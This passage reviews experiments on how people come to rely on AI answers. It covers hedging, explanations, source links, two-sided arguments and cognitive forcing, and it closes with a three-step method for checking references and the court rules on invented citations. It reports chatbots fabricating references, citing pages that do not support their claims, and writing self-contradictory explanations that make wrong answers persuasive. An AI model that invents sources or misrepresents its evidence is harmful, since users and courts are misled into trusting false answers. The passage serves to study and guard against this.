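Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource, including web search. One group had no AI. The others saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers added a hedge to half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems"). They chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong.

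The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

| | Matched right answers | Matched wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| General group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

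People accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers were hedged, but also fewer right ones. No group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were hedged, and the general group was worse, with a lower d′. These rates come from an exploratory analysis that used several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

The benefit is clearest between whole groups: people who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% of those who saw no hedges. General hedges produced a smaller gain, to 67.9%, which could be chance. People who saw first-person hedges also accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers when those had no hedge, so the hedges may have made them warier of the system as a whole. They rated their willingness to use it again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and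 3.36 for those who saw general ones.

It is less clear that first-person hedges are a stronger warning about a particular answer than general hedges. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% when an answer had a general hedge, but only from 79.5% to 73.4% when it had a first-person hedge, and the second drop was not significant.

Hedges placed at random can still help people who are able to check another source. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. The group without AI searched for almost every question and got 74.2% correct, at least as good as any other group. That result depends on the AI being wrong half the time, which made it a poor substitute for searching.

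### Hedging every answer, or only the doubtful ones

Suppose a company added the general hedge to every answer its system gave, and people kept accepting hedged answers at the rates in the table. If the system were right half the time, people's mistakes would fall slightly, from 36 to 34 per 100 questions. If it were right 90% of the time, their mistakes would rise from 11 to 20, because they would reject many more right answers than wrong ones. At these rates, general hedges reduce mistakes only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the limit is about 74%.

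Even this assumes that people go on responding to the hedge once they notice that every answer has one.

Hedges are more useful when they mark the answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a simulation based on their earlier experiment, in which people had rated answers worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". For each answer, they kept only the ratings of the wording that matched the model's internal probability that the answer was right: "not sure" below a lower cut-off, "sure" above a higher one, and "somewhat sure" in between.

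When the wording was matched in this way, people estimated the models' real accuracy more closely than participants who read the default explanations. They were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models, although nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording reliably tracked its accuracy. The analysis used people's probability estimates, so it doesn't provide a false acceptance rate.

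Matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because people seldom knew a better answer than the model's. Matched wording might be more useful to a rater who only has to approve or reject an answer than to a user who needs the right one.

The method also depends on how well the model's internal probability reflects its accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". A long answer with many claims would need a separate estimate for each claim, because a single hedge could cast doubt on the sound claims as well as the faulty one.

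Developers would also have to choose phrases that people understand in the same way. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an answer, 52% relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% on "I'm pretty confident it's". These phrases mean much the same, so a model that used them interchangeably could change how many people relied on its answers even when its confidence stayed the same.

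### Explanations and sources

Explanations give people something to check, but they can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 US adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI answered half of the questions correctly, and its answers came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

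| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

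Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. This made people better at telling the two apart, but still only slightly better than chance.

Adding an explanation to the sources brought back much of the overreliance, but it also led people to accept more right answers. Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how accurate the system is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have been right 74% of the time with an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone.

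The sources seem to have helped partly because some people opened them, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open any. Even those who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

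These results look better than those for the doctors, who gave in to wrong advice more often when it had a supporting citation. The content of the sources may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues used links to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so a careful reader could find evidence against Theta's wrong answers. The doctors saw citations that seemed to support the wrong advice. Bad links might therefore remove the benefit, or even make wrong answers more convincing.

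Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, something else about those questions could account for the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment cannot show how contradictions would affect people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

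Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This might help, since about 70% of people accepted an answer whose own figures showed it was wrong. But a model that writes more consistent explanations would leave fewer contradictions to highlight, even if its answers were no more accurate.

### Arguments for and against the answer

An AI can give reasons why its answer might be wrong instead of explaining why it is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several explanation formats using hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew the basics of these subjects, but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct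 judgement.

Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, a separate argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
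| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, and they accepted more right answers than when they saw the answer alone. This setup resembles a debate in which one model argues both sides. But each group had only 25 people, so the drop in the false acceptance rate from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

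Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided format helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. Full traces left it unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points. On these figures, people who saw the full trace distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as those who saw both sides.

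The researchers also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this measure too, every kind of explanation did better than none. False trust was highest for people who saw only the answer (47.3%) and lowest for those who saw both sides (40.9%).

People judged AI answers less accurately when they found the explanation helpful. When they rated a reasoning trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they rated a trace as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. A company that chose its explanations by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the more misleading ones.

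Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren and colleagues had non-experts judge claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. They varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether it was right, and let participants inspect the evidence behind each verdict. Participants used the evidence in every condition, but they used it less when they had a written explanation. They turned back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is a sensible way to save effort as long as people can tell when an explanation is flawed.

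The experiment is also a chapter of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Another chapter develops explanations of why an automated fact-checker is uncertain. These could show people which piece of evidence leaves a claim unresolved, and so give them a reason to examine it, whereas explanations of a verdict give reasons for calling the claim true or false.

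### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". With an AI system, people might have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

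In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reasoned that people rarely analyse each AI suggestion and explanation, and instead develop general rules about when to follow the AI. They thought explanations do not interrupt this habit, so they tested three designs meant to force people to think about the suggestions. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did.

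People liked and trusted a system less when its forcing design did more to improve their performance. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, also benefited more than others. If a company let its users switch the forcing off, many probably would.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs worked especially poorly for people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). *Who Does What?* (2026) describes a study of three forcing steps meant to protect people from content invented by language models, which pushed them to read, highlight or form their own view first. It cites this study as evidence that forcing can sometimes make automation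 bias worse.

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with, but they may not keep to their own. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, all the students answered before talking to the chatbot, yet those who were unsure usually switched to its answer. Requiring people to answer first may help most on problems they can solve if they try, but it can't give them the knowledge they need to judge a drug interaction.

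### Warnings and incentives

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of changing a language model's advice: adding a disclaimer about relying on it, highlighting the uncertain parts, and leaving the answer implicit. The 400 participants worked on logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. They answered each question alone, saw the advice and then answered again.

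The changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept good advice. The invented checker who became stricter after a warning showed the same pattern. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

Rewards for accuracy have not solved the problem either. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered to their most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people with money at stake on every judgement still accepted about half the wrong answers. Larger rewards might still help, but they can only make people try harder, which is of little use to those who have no way to check an answer.

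Being watched may encourage people to check. Before their main online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. These people opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the main experiment. The tasks also differed, and some people in the smaller study had used prompts that asked for sources, so observation may explain only part of the gap.

### Checking a reference in three steps

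A fixed procedure is better suited to checking references than to checking most claims, because each step has a fairly definite answer. The checker needs to find out whether the work exists, whether its details match the reference and whether it supports the claim.

| Step | What the checker does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Searches for the title in a library catalogue, a legal database or the publisher's site | A real title with invented authors |
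| Do the details match? | Compares the authors, year and publication, and follows the link or identifier | A correct reference to a work that does not support the claim |
| Does it support the claim? | Finds the relevant passage and compares it with the AI's wording | A real source that is itself wrong |

The search for a reference has to be independent of the AI that supplied it, so asking the chatbot whether the reference is real, as Steven Schwartz did, does not verify it. A working link is not enough to show that a reference exists, since some of the fabricated NeurIPS references linked to other papers.

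Finding the relevant passage usually takes longest. It also matters most now that systems with web search seldom invent sources but often cite pages that don't support their claims. A checker with ten minutes could start with the reference the answer depends on. For the question about two drugs, that would be the article that supposedly shows they are safe together. She would learn more from checking one reference fully than from confirming only that three exist.

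Software can do much of the searching and matching, but most of its flags are false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 references are invented, and the software flags 90% of the invented ones and 3% of the real ones. It would flag 18 fakes and about 299 real references, so fewer than 6% of its flags would be right. At two minutes each, a person could still check the flagged references in about 11 hours, compared with 333 hours for the full list.

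Automatic rejection would therefore punish many honest authors, particularly those who cite books, reports or older works missing from the databases. Software that relies on the databases will also accept any fake references they contain.

A language model can compare a source with the claim, as in Onweller and colleagues' audit. This makes large audits possible, but the model may misread the source or lack access to the full text. People who accept its verdict without opening the source are again taking an AI's word for it. They would have better reason to accept the verdict if the tool showed them the passage it used.

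### Rules for lawyers and authors

Courts can punish lawyers for citing invented cases under rules that predate chatbots. In *Mata*, Judge Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) treats checking an AI's output as part of a lawyer's existing duties.

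Some judges added their own requirements. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. In June 2025, the High Court in England warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

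Scientific conferences have also made authors responsible. ICLR, a leading AI conference, required authors to disclose significant use of language models for its 2026 meeting and warned that it could reject papers with invented references without fully reviewing them.

These rules give authors and lawyers a stronger reason to check. They are easiest to enforce against works that don't exist, because anyone can search for the title. A lawyer who confirms only that a case exists could still cite one that supports the other side, and the court wouldn't find out unless someone read the case.
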